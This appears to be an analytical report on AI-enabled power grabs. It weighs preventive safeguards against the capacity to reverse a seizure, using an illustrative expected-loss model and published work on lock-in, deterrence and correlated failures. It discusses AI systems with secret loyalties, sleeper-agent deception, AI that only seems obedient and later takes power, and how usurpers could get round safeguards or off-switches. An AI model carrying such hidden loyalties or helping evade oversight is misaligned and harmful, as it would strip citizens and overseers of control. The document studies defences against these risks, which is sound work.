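# Preventing AI-enabled power grabs versus keeping the ability to reverse them

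## What an AI-enabled power grab is and where it can be stopped

In an AI-enabled power grab, a small group illegitimately takes control of a state, or of an institution of comparable weight, by relying on AI in place of human supporters. The group might be a president and a few aides, some generals, or the head of a company that builds advanced AI. Coups and the slow dismantling of democracies from within both predate AI, but usurpers have always had to win over soldiers, officials and engineers, whose work AI could now do instead. People who worry about this can try to stop the seizure or to make sure that somebody could undo it afterwards. Their time, money and political goodwill are limited, so they have to decide how much to put into each.

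The fullest description of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025. Forethought is a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

### Seizing a state without AI

Davidson describes ordinary coups in *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. In a military coup, senior officers order units to occupy important buildings, intimidate anyone likely to resist and announce their victory over the radio. In an executive coup, a head of state legally removes the checks on their power one by one, filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and rewriting laws. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Forethought counts more than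 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though mature democracies rarely face even an attempted military coup.

Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can take control of a country. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, and most want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the rest will do. A faction that captures the radio station and credibly claims the army's support can change that guess. Davidson suggests that even a tenth of the forces might succeed if the others dislike the new leaders but cannot safely find out that their comrades do too.

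Dependence on other people also limits what a usurper can do after winning. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic regime because discontent had spread so widely that the country no longer worked under military rule. Davidson adds that sufficiently powerful AI might change this, since it could replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs.

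### Three risk factors

Forethought is concerned about AI systems that surpass top human experts at tasks critical to seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. It acknowledged that the AI of April 2025 was far from this level. It estimated that if AI matched the human brain in computational efficiency by 2030, a developer could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock. Forethought identifies three ways such AI would raise the risk of a coup.

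One is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys one leader or a small group. Suppose an army, under pressure from a rival power, replaces soldiers with robots, and the developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Some of them may then obey an illegal order from the head of state. This requires no secrecy. On AXRP, Davidson pointed out that a US president could publicly argue that military AI should simply obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks the argument contradicts the intention of the US Constitution but is not confident that its text, written without robot armies in mind, rules out such an army.

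Another is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its official users but is secretly disposed to serve one person or group. A chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, and eventually the army would buy drones that the successors had designed. The evidence for this risk is partial. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. The worry is about a later period, when AI does most AI research and few people watch the process. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden tampering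 with AI models, also treats company executives as a possible source of tampering, because senior leaders can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. For example, a government might merge all advanced AI development into one project and let only the president and a few officials use its best hacking tools. If the legislature resisted, the president could hack the robots that the army had already deployed, disable some of them and use the rest to impose martial law, even though the developers had built nothing disloyal. According to Forethought, access could become this narrow if rising costs left only one or two developers, if a government centralised the work, or if a developer withheld its most dangerous models from nearly everyone, including its own staff. On AXRP, Davidson was less sure that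 exclusive access alone would be enough for an executive coup. A leader who had it would most obviously use it to get advice on how to place loyal AI throughout the government and the army.

The factors therefore tend to reinforce one another, and a usurper would not need to control everything. Davidson remarked that if a tenth of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the usurper, and developers had designed the rest to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the loyal tenth would be enough.

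How seriously to take the threat of a power grab depends partly on the route. Executive coups have happened in recent decades, so AI would be worsening a known problem. Davidson admits that a coup led by an AI company is more speculative, and offers as the nearest precedent the US fruit company that arranged a military coup in a much poorer country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a similar range of groups that could seize an automated army: foreign enemies, people at the companies that build it, and politicians already in office. The scenarios are invented, and Forethought labels them as illustrations.

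The paper also claims that the danger exists whichever way several disputed questions are settled. The danger is higher if only one project builds the most advanced AI, but the paper argues that it remains serious with several. It applies to autocracies as well as democracies. It also does not require a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend for it. If the AI only seemed obedient, a coup could still succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the people who had used it.

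### Seizure, consolidation and entrenchment

What outsiders can do about a power grab changes as it proceeds. The first phase, the seizure, ends when the group holds the decisive institutions, such as the armed forces and the executive. In the next phase, consolidation, the group removes those who could still displace it, perhaps judges, independent-minded officers, opposition parties or its own early allies. Entrenchment, sometimes called lock-in, is the state in which no one inside or outside can displace the group. The seizure can still be undone during the reversal window, the time between the seizure and entrenchment.

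In these terms, the officers in Ghana completed a seizure but never reached entrenchment. The president in a scenario Davidson described on AXRP, who has a loyal robot army, gets further. This president starts to ignore the legislature and the courts. Drones clear protesters from the streets, probably without killing many of them, because it helps the president to look legitimate. AI systems replace officials who refuse instructions, and a few of those officials go to prison as a warning. After each step, fewer people could remove the president, though it might be hard to tell exactly when nobody could any longer.

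Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* offers the closest published parallel to this division. Under its definition, an actor must acquire power through AI, use it to disempower a majority of people, and embed the result in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". These conditions need not occur in sequence. The paper also has a broader scope that includes economic dominance and control over what people know and believe, and a coup is only one of the routes it describes.

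A successful seizure of power is not necessarily final. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's problem profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. A group that has captured one state still faces other states, which is why the definition of entrenchment refers to people outside the state as well as inside it.

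The boundary between seizure and consolidation is fairly clear in a military coup but blurred in an executive one. Davidson says that people can usually declare an executive coup complete only near the end of the process, when the last real check has gone. To avoid counting the same event in favour of both approaches, this report treats an attempt as prevented if opponents defeat it while it is under way. Reversal begins once the group holds the decisive institutions. Yevgeny Prigozhin's 2023 march towards Moscow therefore counts as prevented, even though his armed columns were already on the road before they turned back. This convention somewhat favours prevention, because it includes many last-minute defences that would count as reversal if every response to an open attack did.

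### Safeguards beforehand and capacity afterwards

A preventive safeguard is a measure meant to stop a seizure from being attempted or from succeeding. Most of the measures that Forethought recommends are of this kind, and three of them give a fair idea of the range:

- A developer can write a rule against helping with coups into its model spec, the document that describes how its AI should behave, and then train the AI to follow the rule.
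- Independent auditors can search a model for secret loyalties, with access to its internal workings and to the data and code behind its training.
- An army can buy its AI from several unconnected developers, so that a loyalty hidden by one of them never reaches the whole force.

Reversal capacity is the means, kept by people outside the group, to remove it after a seizure and before entrenchment. It too can take quite different forms:

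- Workers whom the state still needs can strike or refuse to obey, and so make the country ungovernable.
- A court or another independent body can hold an off-switch for autonomous weapons, hard-coded so that it works whatever the AI has learned in training.
- A legislature, a regional government or an allied country can have advanced AI of its own, strong enough to compete with the usurpers' systems.

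Some of these instruments could help either prevent a power grab or reverse one. Forethought proposes off-switches and the sharing of advanced AI to prevent coups, and they could do that. Whether they could also help reverse a coup depends on who holds them after the seizure. An off-switch in the defence minister's office may stop a rebellious general, but if the minister is one of the plotters, or the plotters have taken over the ministry, it is of no use to anyone who wants to remove them.

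In principle, both kinds of measure are desirable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with AI catastrophes in general, treats prevention and resilience as complementary and recommends that societies build the capacity to recover before a crisis arrives. The same timing applies to power grabs, because people living under a new regime would find it very hard to create an independent off-switch or a rival AI programme from nothing. But this means that both kinds of measure draw on the same resources during the same years.

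Money and skilled people are limited. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who did so full-time. If one researcher spends a year on methods for detecting secret loyalties, that year is a noticeable share of the field's total effort, and it cannot also be spent working out how a deposed parliament would communicate with loyal army units. Political attention is limited too. A legislature that has just fought over compulsory audits of AI companies may be reluctant to start a second fight over who should be able to disable the army's robots.

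Legal authority is a more awkward case because the two aims can conflict. A law that lets ministers inspect AI companies and halt their work guards against a coup by a chief executive, but a president who stages a coup gains control of those same powers. Giving courts or regional governments the means to shut down federal weapons would make such a president easier to remove, but they could misuse that power or lose it to hackers. Other measures, such as sharing AI with several branches of government, may serve both aims.

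Few authors have directly argued how to divide effort between preventing power grabs and keeping the ability to reverse them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call for making prevention a top priority, but they compare safeguards with no safeguards, not with keeping the means to undo a coup. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) comes closer to the question, but for a related danger, AI escaping human control. It presents resilience as more politically tractable than slowing AI development or solving alignment. However, its adversary is an AI system, whereas the adversary in a power grab may be the lawful government, which would have some say over which resilience measures survive.

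Anyone comparing the two positions therefore has to assemble them from premises that named authors put forward, often for other purposes. Both positions can start from the same Forethought paper. Forethought warns that coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, which is a premise for putting prevention first. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the recommended safeguards on the way to power, which is a starting point for arguing for reversal capacity. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours contains versions of both premises, but neither publication uses them to rank prevention against reversal.

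## How to compare prevention with reversal

One way to compare the two approaches is to ask how much harm a government would avert by spending the same money on prevention or on keeping the ability to reverse a power grab. The answer depends on several quantities, such as the chance that a power grab succeeds and the chance that it lasts, which a short formula can separate. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI-enabled power grabs, so the values in the examples below are only illustrative.

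### The expected loss from a power grab

Let *a* be the chance that somebody attempts a power grab within some period, such as the next twenty years, and *s* the chance that an attempt ends in a seizure of power. If *a* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5, the chance of a seizure is 0.2 × 0.5, or one in ten.

After a seizure, people outside the group may manage to remove it. Call the chance of this *r*. The country still suffers a temporary loss, *T*, from whatever the usurpers did in the meantime and from the struggle to remove them. If nobody removes them, the loss is *P*, which covers everything that follows from permanent rule by the group. The average loss after a seizure is therefore (1 − *r*) × *P* + *r* × *T*, and the expected loss over the whole period is:

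*a* × *s* × [(1 − *r*) × *P* + *r* × *T*]

Suppose *r* is 0.2, *P* is 100 and *T* is 5, in arbitrary units. The bracket comes to 80 + 1 = 81, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 81 = 8.1.

Now suppose a government can spend a sum of money either on prevention, which would reduce *s* from 0.5 to 0.45, or on reversal capacity, which would raise *r* from 0.2 to 0.3. Prevention would lower the expected loss to 7.29. Reversal capacity would lower it to 7.15, which is slightly better, even though most seizures would still last. The result depends on how much the money changes each number. In this example, lowering *s* by one percentage point averts a loss of 0.162, while raising *r* by one point averts 0.095. Reversal capacity is therefore the better purchase only if the money raises *r* by at least 1.7 times as many points as it would lower *s*.

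A larger *P* makes it more valuable both to stop a seizure and to undo one, so the fact that permanent rule by a small group would be terrible doesn't show that prevention must come first. The table repeats the comparison under different assumptions. Prevention reduces *s* from 0.5 to 0.45 in every row. Reversal capacity adds ten points to *r* in every row except the last, where the same money adds only one.

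| Assumptions | Expected loss | Averted by prevention | Averted by reversal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.1 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Permanent loss ten times as large (*P* = 1,000) | 80.1 | 8.01 | 9.95 |
| Reversal itself very destructive (*T* = 60) | 9.2 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Reversal very unlikely and hard to improve (*r* rises from 0.02 to 0.03) | 9.81 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Raising the stakes tenfold doesn't change the ranking. As long as *T* is small compared with *P*, prevention dominates only where spending can hardly raise *r*. A low *r* is not enough by itself, because raising *r* from 0.02 to 0.12 would avert 0.95, exactly as much as raising it from 0.2 to 0.3. Someone who wants to put nearly everything into prevention therefore has to show that reversal capacity would remain ineffective even with serious investment, not just that it is weak today.

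The third row matters too. If only a civil war can remove the group, *T* may be a large fraction of *P*, making it considerably more valuable to prevent the seizure than to undo it.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists have used a similar distinction since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. Self-protection is spending that makes a loss less likely, such as better locks on a house. Self-insurance is spending that makes the loss smaller if it happens, such as a sprinkler system. Market insurance moves money from the owner's good outcomes to the bad ones, without changing the likelihood or size of the loss. Ihori and McGuire applied the distinction to countries' security measures in *National Adversity* (2008).

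Healthcare Economist, a blog on health policy, sets out the basic problem of self-protection, in which a person puts costly effort into making a loss less likely. Someone who cares only about average wealth should keep spending until the last pound reduces the expected loss by exactly one pound. By the same rule, a government should keep spending on preventing a power grab until another pound would avert less than a pound of expected loss, and likewise on the capacity to reverse one. If its budget runs out before then, it should divide the money so that the last pound spent on each reduces the expected loss by the same amount.

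Preventive safeguards are self-protection. Reversal capacity is harder to classify, because its category depends on which event counts as the loss. If the loss is the seizure of power, reversal capacity is self-insurance, since it gives the country some chance of suffering *T* instead of *P*. It is unreliable insurance, because in the original example it fails to reduce the loss at all four times out of five. If the loss is permanent rule by the group, reversal capacity is self-protection, because it makes that loss less likely. Someone who cares almost entirely about the permanent outcome therefore has no reason to treat prevention and reversal capacity as different in kind.

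Ehrlich and Becker also studied whether insurance leads people to take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. They showed that it need not when the insurer charges careful customers less, because buying insurance then gives people a reason to take more care. But a country that builds reversal capacity has no insurer to reward it for keeping up its preventive safeguards. A legislature that believes it could always switch off the army's robots might stop paying for audits of the companies that make them. The formula misses this effect because it treats *s* and *r* as though a government could change one without affecting the other.

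Some conclusions in this literature also depend on treating the loss as a single fixed amount. Ehrlich and Becker concluded that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people who have more of one want less of the other. Bourgeon and Picard (2026) found in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability* that this conclusion can fail when losses vary in size and insurance is expensive. The result doesn't transfer directly to coups, because nobody can buy market insurance against them. But the formula for power grabs also treats *P* as a single number, even though a permanent regime might be anything from a fairly mild oligarchy to a tyranny.

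### Dividing a budget between layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) analysed a problem with nearly the same structure in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. The probability of extinction is then *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe occurs, *g* the chance that it becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery.

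Because the three numbers are multiplied together, halving any one halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare relative changes and to ask which number they could halve the most times. The power-grab formula works in almost the same way if *T* is small enough to ignore, since the expected loss is then *P* × *a* × *s* × (1 − *r*). In the original example, reversal capacity came out ahead because it reduced 1 − *r* by 12.5 per cent, from 0.8 to 0.7, while prevention reduced *s* by 10 per cent.

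They also warn that a probability close to 100 per cent may be much harder to halve than a smaller one, which counts against reversal capacity. In their example, once a large asteroid has struck, the catastrophe is almost certain to become global and little can be done about it, so the money should go into deflecting asteroids beforehand or into food supplies for afterwards. If seizing power with advanced AI is like an asteroid strike in this respect, 1 − *r* is close to 1 and will stay there, and the money should go to prevention.

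Whether a power grab is like an asteroid strike is debatable, because people partly determine how hard it would be to undo. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* makes this argument about AI systems that escape human control. It distinguishes incidents where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and suggests that engineering can move some incidents out of the impossible group. Its examples include power stations that people can shut down by hand and autonomous systems whose hardware requires cryptographic authorisation. Similar measures might raise *r* after a power grab, provided that the usurpers do not control the power stations or hold the authorisation keys. That condition is hard to meet when the usurper is the government.

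Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all the layers of defence, because once the cheapest improvements to any one layer have been made, the next pound does more good elsewhere. They add that this argument works only if the total budget is large enough to use up those cheap improvements. A field as small as the study of AI-enabled power grabs might reasonably concentrate on either prevention or reversal, whichever currently offers better opportunities, and turn to the other as the field grows. The argument for defence in depth therefore applies more strongly to how a large government should divide its spending than to what the next ten researchers should do.

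### Deterrence

So far *a* has been a fixed number, but people who think about seizing power presumably consider whether they could keep it. If they expect others to remove them, some won't try. Reversal capacity then averts losses even if nobody ever uses it, because *a* falls as *r* rises.

Preventive safeguards deter attempts in the same way that reversal capacity does. A would-be usurper cares about the chance of seizing power and keeping it, which is *s* × (1 − *r*), or 0.4 in the original example. Suppose *a* is always half of that number, which gives the original 0.2. Reducing *s* to 0.45 then reduces *a* to 0.18, and the expected loss falls to 6.56. Raising *r* to 0.3 reduces *a* to 0.175, and the expected loss falls to 6.26. Deterrence nearly doubles the benefit of each measure, and raising *r* still reduces the expected loss more than reducing *s* does.

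Some historical evidence suggests that coup plotters respond to their chances of success. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu, 2024) argues that the expected outcome of a coup strongly affects whether anyone attempts it. *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, a related analysis by Zhu, covers 491 attempts, of which 49.9 per cent succeeded, and finds that the success rate hardly differs between types of regime. Zhu takes this as a sign that plotters wait for good opportunities. Where a coup would probably fail, few people try, and those who do have found an unusually good chance of success.

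This evidence is more relevant to deterrence by prevention than to deterrence by reversal, since success here presumably means taking power, not keeping it for decades. The 49.9 per cent figure happens to match the illustrative value of *s*, but it describes attempts made without advanced AI by plotters who thought the time was right. It is therefore weak evidence about the odds that a company executive with secretly loyal AI would face.

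The threat of a response from outside powers is a closer parallel to deterrence by reversal. *Safeguarding the promise of integration* (2023) argues that a regional organisation with one economically dominant member is better able to prevent and defeat coups in its member states, because the dominant member needs political stability to get the benefits of integration. Plotters in a small country must consider that a stronger neighbour could make their government unworkable. This is less encouraging for the countries that lead in AI, because someone who seized power in the dominant state would have no stronger neighbour to fear.

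Deterrence also requires usurpers to know about the reversal capacity, but knowing about it helps them defeat it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that deliberate attackers are dangerous partly because they can anticipate and respond to plans for survival. A general who knows that a court holds an off-switch may abandon the plot or arrest the judges on the first night. Usurpers who expect a challenge also have a reason to consolidate power faster and more brutally, which shortens the reversal window and raises *T*. Keeping the capacity secret avoids these problems but deters nobody. The best candidates are measures that still work when usurpers know all about them, such as an allied country's own advanced AI.

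### When one cause defeats both

An attacker facing two layers of defence has to get through both, but how much protection the second layer adds depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

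In power grabs, the most obvious reason prevention and reversal might both fail is a large lead in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. An actor with such an advantage could get past the preventive safeguards and then resist every attempt to remove it. The paper is about rivalry between countries and considers it deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible. A smaller lead could have a similar but weaker effect. The exclusive access that Forethought lists as a risk factor for the seizure would also help the group resist removal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a slower route, in which leaders in AI turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by buying up rare minerals, semiconductor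 materials or sites for power generation before others realise how important they are.

A shared cause can make permanent rule much more likely than the averages of *s* and 1 − *r* suggest. Suppose the usurpers have a large AI lead in half of all cases, and that *s* and 1 − *r* are both 0.9 with the lead and 0.1 without it. Each averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages would put the chance that an attempt leads to permanent rule at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The correct figure is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.41.

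Engineers encountered this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to make software more reliable. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled the probability of errors occurring in several versions at once. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, their central idea is that some inputs are harder to process correctly than others. Two teams can work in complete isolation and still both fail on the hard inputs. If the versions are equally likely to fail on any given input, the chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across inputs. In the power-grab example, the square is 0.25 and the variance is 0.16, for a total of 0.41.

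*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviewed the later research and found clear evidence that using several versions of a program improves reliability, but no agreement about how much. The assumption that the versions fail independently had proved untenable, and the actual dependence was hard to measure. Engineers struggle to measure it even in programs they can run repeatedly, so nobody should expect a precise figure for coups.

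The expected-loss formula can account for shared causes, but only if *r* is the chance of reversal given that a seizure has succeeded. In the example, reversal works in half of all cases. But nine out of ten successful seizures come from the half in which the usurpers have a large AI lead, where reversal works only one time in ten. The chance of reversal after a seizure is therefore 0.18, not 0.5. An analyst who estimates *r* by imagining a typical usurper will overestimate it, because usurpers who get past good preventive safeguards are more likely than most to have a large AI lead.

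The value of reversal capacity therefore also depends heavily on which cases it is designed for. Adding ten points to *r* reduces the chance of permanent rule by 0.045 where the usurpers have a large AI lead, but by only 0.005 where they have none, because prevention already stops most of those attempts. The improvement in the hard cases may well cost more, but it would be the better use of money as long as it cost less than nine times as much.

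Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about alignment techniques. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail and tentatively concluded that many of the failures overlap. They recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in different circumstances from the rest, even over techniques that fail less often. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns AI that pursues the wrong goals. Applied to power grabs, their advice would be that the capacity for reversal should not depend on anything the preventive safeguards rely on. For example, if a legislature's emergency AI system comes from the same developer as the army's drones, one secret loyalty could compromise both.

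### Acting before entrenchment

A power grab can be reversed only if people recognise it and respond before it becomes entrenched. Let *D* be the time from the seizure of power until people who could act realise what has happened, *R* the time they then need to organise and carry out a response, and *E* the time from the seizure to entrenchment. The response can succeed only if *D* + *R* is less than *E*.

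This condition makes *r* change abruptly. Suppose that detection takes two months and the response three, and that entrenchment is equally likely to come at any time in the ten months after the seizure. The response is then in time in half of cases. If a timely response works 40 per cent of the time, *r* is 0.2, as in the original example. Shortening the response by a month raises *r* to 0.24. But if better AI shortens this ten-month period to five months, *r* falls to zero, however well the response would have worked. Shortening the response by a month would then raise *r* from zero to 0.08, twice the earlier gain.

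Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' advice for catastrophes that grow step by step fits this condition well. They recommend detecting damage early, shortening the delay before the response, and making sure that the catastrophe cannot disable the response. A parliament should not keep its only list of loyal commanders on a network run by the defence ministry, just as nobody should store the plan for a power cut on a computer. Shortening the delay involves continuously maintaining the capacity to respond and having plans that people can carry out at once, so a government has to pay for most of a fast response years before a seizure.

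Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish catastrophes that grow through many smaller steps from those that grow through leverage, where a single step multiplies the damage enormously. An executive coup that captures one court or agency at a time resembles the first kind and offers many opportunities to respond. Hacking an army of robots is closer to the second. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that leverage leaves few opportunities to intervene, but that blocking even one step can achieve a great deal. For a robot army, this favours a way to disable the robots over a general plan for resistance.

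The time available may be very short. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and for accidental ones it recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. An automatic response to a coup would have to distinguish illegitimate orders from lawful ones, which is much harder than detecting a fall in share prices. The lengths of *D* and *E* depend on how visible the power grab is and how fast AI is improving.

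### Simplifications in the formula

The formula assumes that a reversal restores legitimate government, but the people who remove a usurper may keep power for themselves, especially if they used advanced AI to do it. A country that restores its old institutions may soon face another attempt, perhaps by people who learned from the first. Both possibilities make *T* larger than it looks.

The calculation also covers only one group making one attempt. If there are several potential usurpers, a measure that stops one may help another. Off-switches and emergency powers over AI companies both carry this risk. Such a measure can raise *a* even while it lowers *s* or raises *r*. A fuller calculation would count the power grabs each measure makes easier, as well as the money it costs.

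## Why irreversibility favours prevention

The case for putting prevention first rests on the claim that an AI-enabled power grab would be permanent. If so, *r*, the chance of removing the group after it seizes power, would stay close to zero however much anyone spent on reversal capacity. Regimes intended to last forever have failed before (Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years), so people who make this claim have to explain what AI would change.

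The most detailed explanation is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They list the reasons governments have fallen or changed in the past, including invasion, rebellion and the deaths of leaders, and argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could weaken or remove each of them. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The philosopher William MacAskill builds on their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Both works are about whether events this century could shape the very distant future, but a regime needn't last nearly that long to matter for the choice between prevention and reversal. A dictatorship that collapsed after 200 years would hardly count as lock-in for them, but everyone alive when it took power would die before it ended.

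### People who could refuse

Rebels have usually needed the regime's army and security services to join them or choose not to stop them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that loyal AI doing the work of soldiers and officials would end this kind of rebellion. Rebels would then have to defeat the regime's forces outright, which they could not do if the regime were strong enough.

Stead and Hobbs describe how both elites and ordinary people would lose their power over a ruler. A head of state who no longer needs generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials to carry out decisions need not fear a challenge from them. Ordinary people would lose the influence that comes from working, spending money and serving in the army. As 80,000 Hours points out, strikes and uprisings are ineffective if people have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to use.

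A regime would still have to deal with people who hated it. To show that this is possible, Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme arrangement in which one AI constantly watches each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, which together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain, cost $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and the world had only enough chips to watch a few million people. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between six and 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the yearly cost per person below $900. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that a dominant regime could manage with much less surveillance, enough to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. MacAskill thinks that a regime might eventually not need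 to watch anyone, because it could choose the preferences of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that made up its future population.

All this assumes that automation is nearly complete. A group could seize power with a robot army years before AI can run the ports, hospitals and electricity grid. During those years, it could disperse a demonstration much more easily than replace a million striking engineers. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Both dates may be too late given recent progress, and the wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, once AI can run a power station, it still has to be installed in every one before it can replace all their staff.

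Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that cybersecurity is a large uncertainty for regimes that have automated everything. A government that runs its whole army on similar software might be vulnerable to a single hack in a way that a government of people is not.

### Aims that outlast the ruler

When a dictator dies, the successor often has different goals. MacAskill describes how a ruler with AGI could prevent this change. The ruler writes a constitution, trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and gives the AGI authority over the robots that make up the army and police. Engineers store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy it. The working copies will change as they learn about the world, so the regime periodically reloads the original and has it check whether they still pursue the same goal. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of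 Madison and Hamilton whenever somebody disputes the meaning of the US Constitution.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that digital storage is the easy technical problem, because the chance that random damage corrupts most copies of a file falls exponentially with the number of copies. They are less sure that an AI's goals would stay the same as it learned new things. A cautious regime could regularly reset its AI systems to a state it had already tested, or present the same decision to many copies of the original AI, with the evidence in a different order each time, and take a vote. They think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate drift in the AI's goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

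The regime would also need to solve the alignment problem, though an easier version than the one AI companies face, because roughly human-level AI would be enough. A dominant regime could also ban more capable competitors, which would let it use slow, expensive methods to check its own systems. If it still failed, the likely result would be rule by misaligned AI, which would not restore the deposed parliament.

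Finnveden and colleagues cite mixed historical evidence on how much it would matter if rulers' aims no longer died with them. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because dictators usually lose power for other reasons first.

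Considering overthrow and death together makes these findings easier to reconcile. Suppose a ruler has an 8 per cent chance of being overthrown each year and a 2 per cent chance of dying. The average rule lasts about ten years. Removing only the risk of death would extend it to 12.5 years, while removing only the risk of overthrow would extend it to 50. If both risks were removed, nothing would end it. Preserving a ruler's aims after death therefore adds little to the life of a regime that its own army might topple, but it makes a regime that nobody can topple permanent instead of lasting about a generation.

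Reversal would also be harder. Arresting the dictator would not restore the old order if the AI that controlled the police still had the goal of upholding the dictator's constitution. People planning a reversal would need a way to remove the people who had commissioned such systems and to retrain, replace or switch off the systems themselves.

A ruler might choose not to do any of this, but a country that depends on its ruler's goodwill has no ability to reverse a power grab. Finnveden and colleagues mostly make claims about what is feasible, and they allow that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could never revise. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could give up power or change their mind after long reflection, but thinks this unlikely because dictators never have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them.

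### No rival outside

The strongest claims in *AGI and Lock-in* apply to an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Without that dominance, the argument is much weaker, because foreign powers have ended many regimes that faced little danger at home. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that one country, company or alliance will dominate the world in the decades after AGI, because AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

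This condition is hard for a usurper to meet. One way for a country to become dominant is to outgrow the rest of the world economically. According to 80,000 Hours, it would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No country now produces more than a quarter of world output. A group that seized the United States or China while that country led in AI might be able to go on to dominate the world, but seizing almost any other country would not be enough.

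MacAskill suggests ways a regime might survive without dominating other states. Technology could make defence so much easier than attack that every state keeps what it has. Past periods when defence had the advantage, such as those of castles and trenches, ended when someone invented a better way to attack, but at some point there may be no better weapons left to invent. Two governments could also build AI systems that permanently enforce a treaty between them. 80,000 Hours notes that a state could also use threats to make others promise to recognise its regime permanently. These possibilities are more speculative than automating an army, and a regime that depended on them would remain exposed to foreign pressure until they arrived.

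### From ten years to for ever

The gap between seizure and entrenchment may be shorter than it seems, even if permanent rule would require an automated economy, reliably aligned AI and safety from foreign powers. MacAskill gives a good reason, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose a government can make itself very likely to survive for ten years. It uses those years to develop the means to survive for another 20, and then uses the 20 to secure 40 more. The government can start without the technology for permanent rule, as long as it improves its security faster than its existing protection runs out.

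This effect could be strong. Suppose the regime has a 20 per cent chance of falling in its first ten years, 10 per cent in the next 20, 5 per cent in the next 40, and so on, with the chance halving each time the period doubles. The chance that it never falls is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × …, or about 65 per cent. If the chance of falling stayed at 20 per cent in every period, the regime would certainly fall eventually.

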